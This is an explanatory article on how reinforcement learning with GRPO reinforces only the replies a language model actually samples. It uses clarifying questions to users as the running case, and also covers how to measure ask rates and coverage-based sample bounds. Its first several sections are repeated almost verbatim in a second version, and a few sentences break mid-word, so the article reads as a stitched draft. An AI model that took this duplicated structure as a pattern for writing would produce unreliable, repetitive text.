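# Exploration in reinforcement learning of language models: whether models find useful conversational strategies without injected examples

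## How reinforcement learning reinforces only what a model samples

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule grades the outcome, and the training algorithm makes the better-graded actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to improve a model that has already learned to predict text. An action can be graded only after the system has tried it, so the method needs exploration. A language model's actions are the texts it writes, and exploration here means the range of replies it produces during training. Some useful replies, such as a question to the user, hardly ever appear in that range.

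*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) starts from such a case. A user looking at a company's accounts asks for the operating loss carryforward, the past losses that the company may set against later taxable profits. The table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Models trained to follow instructions often answer for one year without mentioning the other. In the paper's illustration, the model wrongly combines the two figures. A person would probably ask which year. The example comes from *PACIFIC* (2022), a collection of questions about financial tables and text. Only about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, so asking every time would also be a bad habit.

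### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. To use invented numbers, a policy might respond to the carryforward question by giving 60% to the 2019 figure, a little under 40% to the 2018 figure, and one in ten thousand to "Which year do you mean?"

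Supervised finetuning (SFT) is one way to change these probabilities. Developers write or collect example replies, and training raises the probability of each token in them. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of the example's tokens, given the prompt. The model learns to imitate the example even if it has never produced anything like it.

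In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own text instead of copying examples. Each complete conversation or answer sampled from it is called a rollout, and a program scores each rollout. Under an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, and is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, in a textbook on training from human feedback, reduces the update to the direction in which to move the model's weights to make the sampled reply more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the reply was. A positive number makes the reply more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

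A raw score of 1 is a poor choice for that number, since on an easy problem a right answer is nothing special. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces it with a comparison. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the group's average. The result is the advantage, which Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, define as follows:

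advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 1/8, so the right answer lies 7/8 above the mean. The variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, which makes the standard deviation √7/8. Divide, and the successful rollout has an advantage of √7, about 2.65. Each of the seven failures has −1/√7, about −0.38, and the eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight gives about 2.47 for the success.)

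More generally, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The advantage is 1 when half the group succeeds and nearly 8 when one in 64 does. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes strongly, though most versions clip the update to limit how much one step can change the model. The main problem with a rare success is that it may not appear in a group at all, since its rarity does little harm once it has.

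### What an unsampled reply receives

This is exactly true of the simplest policy, a table with one adjustable score per reply and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities. In a single GRPO step, ignoring clipping and penalties, a reply's score changes in proportion to the sum of the advantages of the rollouts in which it appeared, minus the reply's probability times the sum of all the advantages in the group. The group's advantages sum to zero, so the score of a reply that appeared in none of the rollouts does not change, however good the reply is. Its probability may still drift as the scores of other replies change, but the drift does not depend on the reply's quality.

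An unsampled reply gets no direct reward signal, but training on other replies can still change its probability, because all replies in a real language model share the same weights. For example, a model that learns to ask questions in one kind of conversation may start asking them in another.

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the formula's numerator is zero and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) In the version that Cook and colleagues use, only a penalty for moving away from a reference model remains, which if anything preserves the model's existing behavior.

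Penalising rollouts that fail to ask about an ambiguous request has no effect when no rollout in the group asks. Li and colleagues subtract 0.3 from each rollout that fails to ask. If every rollout in a group loses 0.3, the group's mean also falls by 0.3, so the advantages do not change. If a model asks a question in one of every 10,000 replies, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight will contain a question.

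A model can still have some probability of producing a behaviour that never appears in a test. After SFT, Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model asked no clarifying questions on PACIFIC's 1,952 test items. After reinforcement learning, it asked them on 87% of the ambiguous items and 26% of the clear ones. Questions almost certainly appeared in some training rollouts, because the two rewards that encourage asking can favour a question only if the group of rollouts contains one. The SFT data included clarifying dialogues, so the model did not discover the behaviour from nothing.

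### What the user knows and the model does not

Both of these groups describe conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making a series of decisions with only part of the relevant information. In Cook and colleagues' version, a student model works on mathematics or code with a teacher. The state at each turn consists of the conversation so far and the teacher's private knowledge, but the student sees only the conversation. The student's action is its next message. The teacher's reply depends on both that message and the private knowledge, so it can reveal some of that knowledge for the student to use on the next turn.

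The private information can be a correct solution, the output of a program that checks attempts, or the full version of an incomplete request. In Li and colleagues' version, it is what the user really means. At each step the policy may reason, ask a question, or give an answer, which ends the conversation. During training, a user simulator, usually another language model, plays the user and holds the private information.

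In the carryforward question, the only hidden information is the year. Suppose the user means the more likely year with probability p. The best immediate answer is right with probability p. If the policy asks which year and the user answers clearly, the final answer can be right every time, so under an outcome reward, asking raises the expected reward by 1 − p. At even odds, the gain is 0.5, half the full reward. If 95% of users mean the latest year, the gain is only 0.05, and a penalty of 0.1 for the extra turn would make asking a net loss. Asking about something else, such as whether the user wants the figure in thousands, gains nothing here because the reply doesn't reveal the year.

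### Rarely tried, or not worth trying

A model may still never ask questions after training. One explanation is an exploration problem, in which asking would have earned more reward, but too few rollouts contained a question for the algorithm to reinforce asking. The other is an incentive problem, in which rollouts with questions scored no better than those with immediate answers.

If all eight rollouts on the carryforward question answer at once, four correctly and four incorrectly, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. Training then changes which answers the model guesses but not its tendency to guess instead of asking. If one rollout asks for the year, receives it and answers correctly, while three of the other seven guess right, that rollout has an advantage of +1 and asking becomes more likely. In single-turn training, the conversation ends after the model's first message, so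 a rollout that asks scores 0. If four of the other seven guess right, its advantage is −1 and training makes asking less likely, which is the correct update for that reward.

Exploration problems and incentive problems need different fixes. Sampling more, or seeding the behaviour with examples, helps with an exploration problem. Cook and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone made questions somewhat more frequent, and that a prior round of SFT on dialogues with injected questions, which they call Q-priming, made them much more frequent. With an incentive problem, more sampling only produces more questions for the algorithm to suppress, and the trainer has to change the reward or the environment. The finished model looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires going back to the training rollouts, counting the questions, and comparing their rewards with those of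 immediate answers on the same problems.

### Why chat models answer at once

An incentive problem at one stage of training can cause an exploration problem at a later stage. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence. It stud ​ied grounding acts, which speakers use to check that they understand each other, in the form of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. The researchers took 100 human conversations each from emotional support, English teaching and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of the expert's messages, given the real conversation up to that point.

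On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. The model asked no clarifying questions in support or persuasion, while people asked them in 3.05% and 0.28% of their messages. In teaching, the rates were 0.57% for the model and 3.77% for people. The human rates are low too, so the aim can hardly be a model that asks all the time.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. SFT made no clear difference. Preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better-rated of two replies, reduced the agreement between the model and the human experts about when to use these acts. The share of messages with a clarifying question was below 1% both before and after, so this result is better evidence about timing than about frequency. The training data are stronger evidence, since questions appeared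 in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues blame training on single steps. This seems right to me only in the sense that the arithmetic above predicts it, because a rating of one reply leaves out the better answer that a question would have led to two turns later.

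## How reinforcement learning reinforces only what a model samples

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule grades the outcome, and the training algorithm makes the better-graded actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to improve a model that has already learned to predict text. The scoring rule can grade only what the system has tried, so the method needs exploration. A language model's actions are the texts it writes, so exploration here means the range of replies the model produces during training. Some useful replies, such as asking the user a question, hardly ever appear in that range.

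*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) starts from such a case. A user looking at a company's accounts asks for the operating loss carryforward, the past losses that the company may set against later taxable profits. The table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Models trained to follow instructions often pick one year and answer without mentioning the other. In the paper's illustration, the model makes the worse mistake of combining the two figures. A person would probably ask which year. The example comes from *PACIFIC* (2022), a collection of questions about financial tables and text. Only about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, so asking for clarification every time would usually be unnecessary.

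### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. To use invented numbers, a policy might respond to the carryforward question with the 2019 figure 60% of the time, the 2018 figure a little under 40% of the time, and "Which year do you mean?" 0.01% of the time.

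One way to change these probabilities is supervised finetuning (SFT). Developers write or collect example replies, and training raises the probability of each token in them. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of the example's tokens, given the prompt. The model learns by imitation, so it doesn't need to have produced anything like the example before.

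In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own text instead of copying examples. Each complete conversation or answer it samples is called a rollout, and a program scores it. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so earlier steps earn no separate reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, reduces the update to the product of the direction to move the model's weights to make the sampled reply more likely and a number for how good the reply was. The update makes the reply more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

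A raw score of 1 is a poor choice for that number, since on an easy problem a right answer is nothing special. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces it with a comparison. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the group's average. The result is the advantage, which Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, define as follows:

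advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 1/8, so the right answer lies 7/8 above the mean. The variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, which makes the standard deviation √7/8. Divide, and the successful rollout has an advantage of √7, about 2.65. Each of the seven failures has −1/√7, about −0.38, and the eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight gives about 2.47 for the success.)

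More generally, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The advantage is 1 when half the samples succeed and nearly 8 when one in 64 does. GRPO therefore weights rare successes heavily, though the usual version clips the update to limit how far one step can go. Rarity does little harm once a success has appeared in a group, but a rare success may not appear at all.

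### What an unsampled reply receives

This holds exactly for the simplest possible policy, a table with one adjustable score per reply and a standard function (the softmax) that turns the scores into probabilities. In a single GRPO step, ignoring clipping and penalties, the change in a reply's score is proportional to the sum of the advantages of the rollouts in which it appeared, minus its probability times the sum of all the advantages in the group. That last sum is zero, so if a reply appeared in none of the rollouts, its score does not change, however good the reply would have been. Its probability may still shift as the scores of other replies change, but that shift does not depend on the reply's quality.

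In a real language model, an unsampled reply gets no *direct* reward signal, but training on other replies can still change its probability because all replies share the same weights. For example, a model that learns to ask questions in one kind of conversation may start asking them in another.

The model also learns nothing from the rewards when they are equal across a group. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) In the version that Cook and colleagues use, the only remaining term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which if anything preserves existing behavior.

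Penalising every rollout that fails to ask about an ambiguous request has no effect when no rollout in the group asks a question. Li and colleagues subtract 0.3 for this failure, but if every rollout loses 0.3, the mean also falls by 0.3 and the advantages do not change. If a model asks a question in one of every ten thousand replies, a group of eight contains a question about once in 1,250 groups.

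However, a behaviour that never appears in an evaluation can still have a nonzero probability. After SFT, Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model asked no clarifying questions on 1,952 PACIFIC items, but after reinforcement learning it asked them on 87% of the ambiguous items and 26% of the clear ones. The model almost certainly asked questions in some training rollouts, because the two rewards that encourage asking can favour a question only in a group of rollouts that contains one. The SFT data contained clarifying dialogues, so the model did not discover the strategy from scratch.

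### What the user knows and the model does not

Li's group and Cook's group both describe conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making a series of decisions with only part of the relevant information. In Cook and colleagues' version, a student model works on mathematics or code with a teacher. The state at each turn consists of the conversation so far and the teacher's private knowledge, but the student observes only the conversation. The student's action is its next message. The teacher's reply depends on both that message and the private knowledge, so it can reveal some of that knowledge for the student to use on the next turn.

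During training, a user simulator, usually another language model, plays the user and holds information hidden from the policy. This information can be a correct solution, the output of a program that checks attempts, or the full version of an incomplete request. In Li and colleagues' version, it is what the user really means, and the policy may reason, ask or answer at each step. An answer ends the conversation.

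In the carryforward question, the only hidden information is which year the user means. If the user means the more likely year with probability p, the best immediate answer is right with probability p. If the policy asks which year and the user answers clearly, the final answer can be right every time, so under an outcome reward, asking adds 1 − p to the expected reward. At even odds that is 0.5, half of the maximum reward. If 95% of users mean the latest year, asking adds only 0.05, and a penalty of 0.1 for the extra turn would outweigh the gain. Asking about something else, such as whether the user wants the figure in thousands, adds nothing here because the reply doesn't reveal the year.

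### Rarely tried, or not worth trying

A model may still never ask questions after training. One explanation is an exploration problem, where asking would have earned a higher reward but too few rollouts contained a question for training to reinforce it. The other is an incentive problem, where rollouts with questions scored no better than immediate answers.

If all eight rollouts on the carryforward question answer at once, four correctly and four not, the advantages are +1 and −1, and training changes which answers the model guesses but not its tendency to guess. If one rollout asks for the year, gets it and answers correctly, while three of the other seven guess right, the rollout that asks has an advantage of +1 and asking becomes more likely. In single-turn training, however, the conversation ends after the model's first message, so the rollout that asks scores 0. If four of the other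 seven guess right, its advantage is −1, and the algorithm makes asking less likely, which is the correct update for that reward.

Exploration problems and incentive problems need different fixes. Sampling more, or seeding the behaviour with examples, helps with an exploration problem. Cook and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone made questions somewhat more frequent, and that a prior round of SFT on dialogues with injected questions, which they call Q-priming, made them much more frequent. An incentive problem requires a change to the reward or the environment, because more sampling only gives the algorithm more questions to suppress. The finished model looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting the questions in the training rollouts and comparing their rewards with those of immediate answers on the same problems.

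### Why chat models answer at once

An exploration problem at one stage of training can result from an incentive problem at an earlier stage. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They studied grounding acts, which are the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements that speakers use to check that they understand each other. Using 100 human conversations each from emotional support, English teaching and persuasion, they had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of the expert's messages, given the real conversation up to that point.

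On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. Clarifying questions made up 0.57% of the model's messages in teaching and none in support or persuasion. For people, the rates were 3.77% in teaching, 3.05% in support and 0.28% in persuasion. These human rates are also low, so the aim can hardly be a model that asks all the time.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. SFT made no clear difference. Preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better-rated of two replies, made the model agree less with human experts about when to use these acts. Fewer than 1% of messages contained a clarifying question both before and after, so this part of the experiment is better evidence about timing than about frequency. The preference data are more informative, with questions in 13.77%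 of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues point to training on single steps as an explanation, which is plausible because a rating of one reply leaves out the better answer that a question would have led to two turns later.

Scoring by accuracy alone has a similar effect. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that guessing is the highest-scoring policy if abstaining earns nothing.

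Failure to notice ambiguity seems to be a smaller reason that models rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten somewhat older models a mix of ambiguous and clear questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but also many of the clear ones. When simply asked to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. This is fairly encouraging for teaching models to ask through reinforcement learning, since they have much of the necessary skill before that training starts.

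Models do measurably worse when they answer too early. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits ordinary benchmark problems into pieces called shards. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. The first of the problem's five shards contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. The other four give the opponent, the rate, the target and the melting. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three.

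A user simulator holds all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing one that fits the conversation. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the models performed on average 39% worse than when they got the whole problem in one message. When they got all the shards at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their single-message performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models tended to propose full solutions early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report that warning the models that the conversation would be incomplete and multi-turn raised performance by only about 1%.

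The benchmark is weaker evidence about whether models ask questions than about whether they answer too early. Its simulator reveals a new shard each turn whether or not the model asks, so a model can collect all the information just by waiting. A policy trained in that environment could learn to wait instead of ask.

### What newer models do

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in question answering with document retrieval, where even the top scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a measure of answer accuracy.

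Newer models differ greatly in how often they ask users questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete workplace tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Sadi and colleagues removed the key reference from factual questions, leaving questions such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification on 33.7% of them and answered the rest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

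How often a model asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that manages its context and tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models in four harnesses and found that the rate of clarification requests varied more between harnesses than between models. A rate measured in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in rollouts that use another.

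Chat models do now ask some questions. If GPT-5.2's rate of 52% held evenly across tasks, nearly every group of eight rollouts would contain a question, while a group from Gemini 3 Flash might contain none. But many of the questions models ask are not useful. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, carry out browser tasks for simulated users who left out some of their requirements. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about an omitted requirement. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the lost performance. A model can therefore ask fairly often and still produce few questions worth reinforcing.

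## Measuring how often a model asks

Before reinforcement learning starts, a trainer can estimate how often the model will ask questions that training could reinforce, using only the starting model, the training problems and the user simulator. The trainer measures two rates. The ask rate is the share of conversations in which the model asks at least one question, and the useful-ask rate is the share in which it asks a question whose answer raises its reward. The useful-ask rate matters more for training but takes more work to measure.

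### Sampling the conversations

The test conversations should use the same prompt, harness, user simulator and turn limit as the training rollouts, because small differences can change how often the model asks. Su and Cardie found that attaching retrieved passages to a question made models even less likely to ask for clarification, so a rate measured on questions alone would be too high for a training run that attaches documents.

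The temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, should match too. At 1 the model draws each token according to its computed probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). Many researchers train at one temperature and test at another. For example, in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained models to work out which product a shopper means. They sampled the GRPO rollouts at 0.8 but tested with greedy decoding.

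Greedy decoding hides rare behaviour. Suppose the first word decides whether a reply is a question, and on every problem the model has a 10% chance of starting with a question. With greedy decoding, it would never ask one, even though more than half of all groups of eight training rollouts would contain a question. If the chance were 60%, it would ask every time. Greedy conversations also don't repeat reliably. When Laban and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for both the model and the user simulator, good and bad runs of the same task still differed by about 30 points.

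Measuring a rare behaviour also takes a large sample. At an ask rate of 1%, a thousand conversations will contain about ten questions, give or take three. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes ten thousand conversations. If none of n conversations contains a question, the rate is probably below 3/n (the usual 95% bound). Li and colleagues' model asked no questions on 1,952 test items before reinforcement learning, which would put its rate below about 0.15% if they had sampled at the training temperature. Rates that low do occur. Qwen-7B asked for clarification less than 0.1% of the time in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026). The bound assumes independent conversations, so it is better to sample a few conversations on each of many problems than hundreds on a handful.

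A model's ask rate needs to be measured separately on ambiguous and clear requests. In PACIFIC, 16% of the questions are ambiguous. A model that asks for clarification on 10% of those and never on the clear ones has an overall ask rate of 1.6%, the same as a model that asks on 1.6% of both kinds. Selectivity, the ask rate on ambiguous requests minus the ask rate on clear ones, is 10 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

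### Classifying each turn

Laban and colleagues sort each of the model's turns into seven types, adapting an earlier scheme by Herlihy and colleagues. They illustrate the types with a problem about how far a dog is from a house:

| Type | What the turn contains |
|---|---|
| Answer attempt | A complete answer, such as "50 meters" |
| Clarification | One brief question about one aspect, such as how long the dog ran |
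| Interrogation | Several questions at once |
| Discussion | Talk about the problem, with no answer, question or refusal |
| Hedging | Several answers, each under a different assumption |
| Refusal | A refusal with no question or request |
| Missing | Nothing |

The ask rate has to include both clarifications and interrogations. Measuring it also requires a rule for separating answers from discussions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, which uses the same types, counts a turn as an answer attempt only if the conversation could end there with the user having a final answer. A hint at what an answer might look like does not count.

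Some replies both give an answer and ask a question. The seven types allow only one label per reply, while Su and Cardie's labels can overlap. One label is enough when any answer ends the conversation, because the user never replies to the question. In Cook and colleagues' training, a wrong answer leaves the conversation open until the turn limit, so both the answer and the question are worth recording.

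Another language model usually classifies the turns. Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and checked 200 conversations by hand, finding that about 95% of its labels were right. Cook and colleagues used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. An accuracy of 95% is fine for comparing common types of turn but may be far too low for a rare one. Suppose the model asks a question in 0.1% of turns, and the classifier labels all of these correctly but also mislabels 1% of the other turns as questions. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven turns labelled as questions will be false positives. Because a rare behaviour produces few flagged turns, someone can read them all.

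### Questions that reveal nothing

A question mark is a poor sign that a model wants information. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's experiment, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played a shopping assistant, and a simple rule counted a reply as a question if it ended with a question mark or began with a word like "which" or "would". On 960 development conversations, the rule counted 368 first replies as questions, or 38%. At least 234 of them were offers or follow-ups such as "Is there anything else you need help with?" Only 6 asked which object the customer meant, which is 0.6% of the conversations. (The questions were also more common on requests that needed none.)

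If the model had asked questions at these rates in training, the rule would have predicted a question in 98% of groups of eight, and a question about which object the customer meant in 5%.

Offers can also distort the useful-ask rate. In one conversation, the model picked a pair of jeans without asking, quoted a price and offered to add them to the cart. The reply contained the word "priced" and ended with a question mark, so the environment treated it as a question about price, and the scripted customer gave the price of the right pair. Even with such accidental matches, about 87% of the model's questions ruled out no candidates.

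The most direct test of whether a question is useful is to continue the same conversation with and without it. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did this on 150 training conversations, to prepare a small model that chooses between asking and answering. At each turn, they copied the conversation and had the model answer immediately in one branch and ask a question before answering in the other. They ran each branch twice, using the same random seeds for both, and compared the average rewards after subtracting 0.1 for the question. Tasks where the final answer varies a lot would need more than two runs.

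The result depends on what the model does with the reply. A well-chosen question earns no reward if the model then makes an arithmetic mistake, so training will not reinforce asking it. An easier test, used in PersonaCUABench, checks whether each question asks for missing information. This test can overstate the useful-ask rate because it doesn't measure what happens after the reply.

### From a rate to a training signal

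If the model asks in a share p of its rollouts, the probability that a group of G rollouts contains at least one question is

1 − (1 − p)^G

Cook and colleagues trained for one pass over 2,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. The table shows what a run of that size would contain if the ask rate stayed constant, every problem called for a question, and a quarter of the questions were useful.

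| Ask rate | Groups of 8 with a question | Rollouts with a question | Rollouts with a useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 16 | 4 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 160 | 40 |
| 10% | 57% | 1,600 | 400 |

Four useful questions in 16,000 rollouts is very little to learn from, and there is about a 2% chance of getting none. A mixed dataset makes learning harder. If only 16% of the 2,000 problems are ambiguous, the model gets 320 chances to learn that asking helps, and an ask rate of 1% yields about six useful questions in the whole run.

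The formula also assumes the same ask rate on every problem. If the model instead asks half the time on one problem in fifty and never on the others, the average is still 1%, but only 2% of groups will contain a question, not 7.7%. The useful questions will also come from a narrow set of problems.

It is therefore better to estimate the chance for each problem and average the results. Researchers already do this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts, though they dispute what it shows about a model's abilities. With a handful of samples per problem, putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. Its replacement takes n samples, counts the c successes, and computes the chance that k of the n samples, drawn without replacement,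 include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For questions, a success is a rollout with a useful question, and k is the group size. If one of 16 rollouts contains a useful question, the formula gives a 50% chance that a group of eight will include one, while the simpler calculation gives 40%.

This kind of measurement may help predict whether a training method will work. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) added strategy instructions to mathematics problems during training. The instructions did not raise a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@256 before training, and training with them brought no improvement. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with them raised accuracy by 5.0% over ordinary training. Dilkes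 et al. suggest comparing pass@k with and without the instructions before training, as a test that takes little compute. That seems sensible, although two model sizes are not much evidence.

### How long the search takes

A simple model shows how the starting rate affects training time. Suppose that on every problem the policy either asks, with probability p, or answers at once. Asking always earns a reward of 1, and answering at once always earns 0. Training adjusts one number, the log-odds of asking, ln(p/(1 − p)).

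In one GRPO step, the push on this number is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that asked, divided by G. When p is far below 1/G, a group hardly ever contains more than one question. The chance that it contains one is about Gp, and the rollout that asked then has an advantage of √(G − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight. The average push is therefore

Gp × √(G − 1) ÷ G = p√(G − 1)

At an ask rate of 1% and a group size of eight, this gives 0.0265. The exact average, including groups with two or more questions, is 0.0258.

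Let η be the distance that the log-odds move per unit of push, which depends mainly on the learning rate. While p is small, a small change in the log-odds is nearly the same as a proportional change in p, so p grows by about η√(G − 1)p² per step. If p starts at p₀, the number of steps until asking is common is roughly

1 / (η p₀ √(G − 1))

A model that starts with an ask rate of 0.1% will need about ten times as many steps to learn to ask as one that starts at 1%. The first doubling, from 0.1% to 0.2%, takes half of those steps, because each increase in the rate speeds up the next. The ask rate should therefore stay almost flat for a long time and rise steeply at the end of training. A flat curve halfway through a run is only weak evidence that the model will never learn to ask.

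Increasing the group size from eight rollouts per problem to 64 triples the average push, since √63 is three times √7. If each step still covers the same number of problems, it needs eight times as many rollouts, which is a poor use of them when the trainer could run more steps instead. If the trainer keeps the total number of rollouts per step the same and uses fewer problems, the push triples without extra rollouts, but the updates become noisier because each step depends on fewer problems.

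Real training breaks several of the model's assumptions, and most of these differences slow the search. For example, immediate answers are sometimes right. If they succeed half the time, a rare question that always leads to success gets an average push of about 0.93p instead of 2.65p, so learning takes nearly three times as long. If questions and immediate answers succeed equally often, the average push is zero and the search never ends. When most questions are useless, the relevant starting rate is closer to the useful-ask rate than to the ask rate.

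A penalty for moving away from the starting model also holds the ask rate down, though Cook and colleagues set theirs to zero. Common optimisers rescale their updates, so η will not stay constant. At very low ask rates, the timing of the takeoff also depends on luck, because one early question can make it come much sooner. The simple model also leaves out the spread of asking from one type of problem to another, which may greatly speed up the rise in asking.

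Some versions of GRPO, such as the DAPO method that Dilkes and colleagues used, discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. Every step then provides a learning signal but requires more sampling. In the simple model, the total number of rollouts still grows as 1/p₀.

### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a more general version of this dependence on the starting model in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They use "coverage" to mean how much probability the starting model gives to good responses. Their target policy maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, across all prompts and responses, of the target policy's probability to the starting model's, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

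In the two-option model, suppose the starting model asks 0.1% of the time. If β is 0.1, the best policy asks about 96% of the time, so the coefficient is about 960. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the coefficient approaches 1/p, or 1,000, so it depends on p in the same way as the search time. Strengthening the penalty to β = 0.2 makes the target easier to reach, with a coefficient of about 130, because the best policy then asks only 13% of the time.

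The coefficient is roughly the number of responses that someone would have to sample from the starting model before finding a good one by chance. Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses that get a reward from the number that the algorithm samples from the model. Ordinary methods reward everything they sample, so poor coverage raises both numbers. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm that seeks out informative responses can keep the number of rewarded responses low even when coverage is poor.

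Foster and colleagues prove that the second cost is harder to avoid. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must either collect rewards for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or draw a number of samples on the order of the smallest of three quantities:

- the coverage coefficient
- e^(1/(2β))
- e^(β²d/2), where d is the number of features that describe a response

The proof uses a problem with one good response among many bad ones. The starting model rarely produces the good response, and the trained model also rarely does until its parameters point almost exactly in the right direction. The algorithm can either search the possible directions, which takes time exponential in d, or keep sampling from the starting model until the good response appears.

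The paper also gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses both computation and reward requests efficiently. It samples many responses but requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from earlier ones. This saves money when grading is expensive, for example when people do it. It would help less with conversations where a program checks the final answer, since most of the cost there comes from generating the conversation.

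A more encouraging result of theirs concerns responses that are very unlikely as a whole even though each step is fairly likely given the steps before it. If the target policy gives each step at most twice the starting model's probability, the coefficient for a whole response of H steps can still reach 2^H. Under extra assumptions, including the ability to go back to an earlier point and try a different continuation, the resources an algorithm needs can depend on the ratio for single steps instead. This may help with clarifying questions, if starting one is unlikely but the rest of the sentence is likely once it has started.

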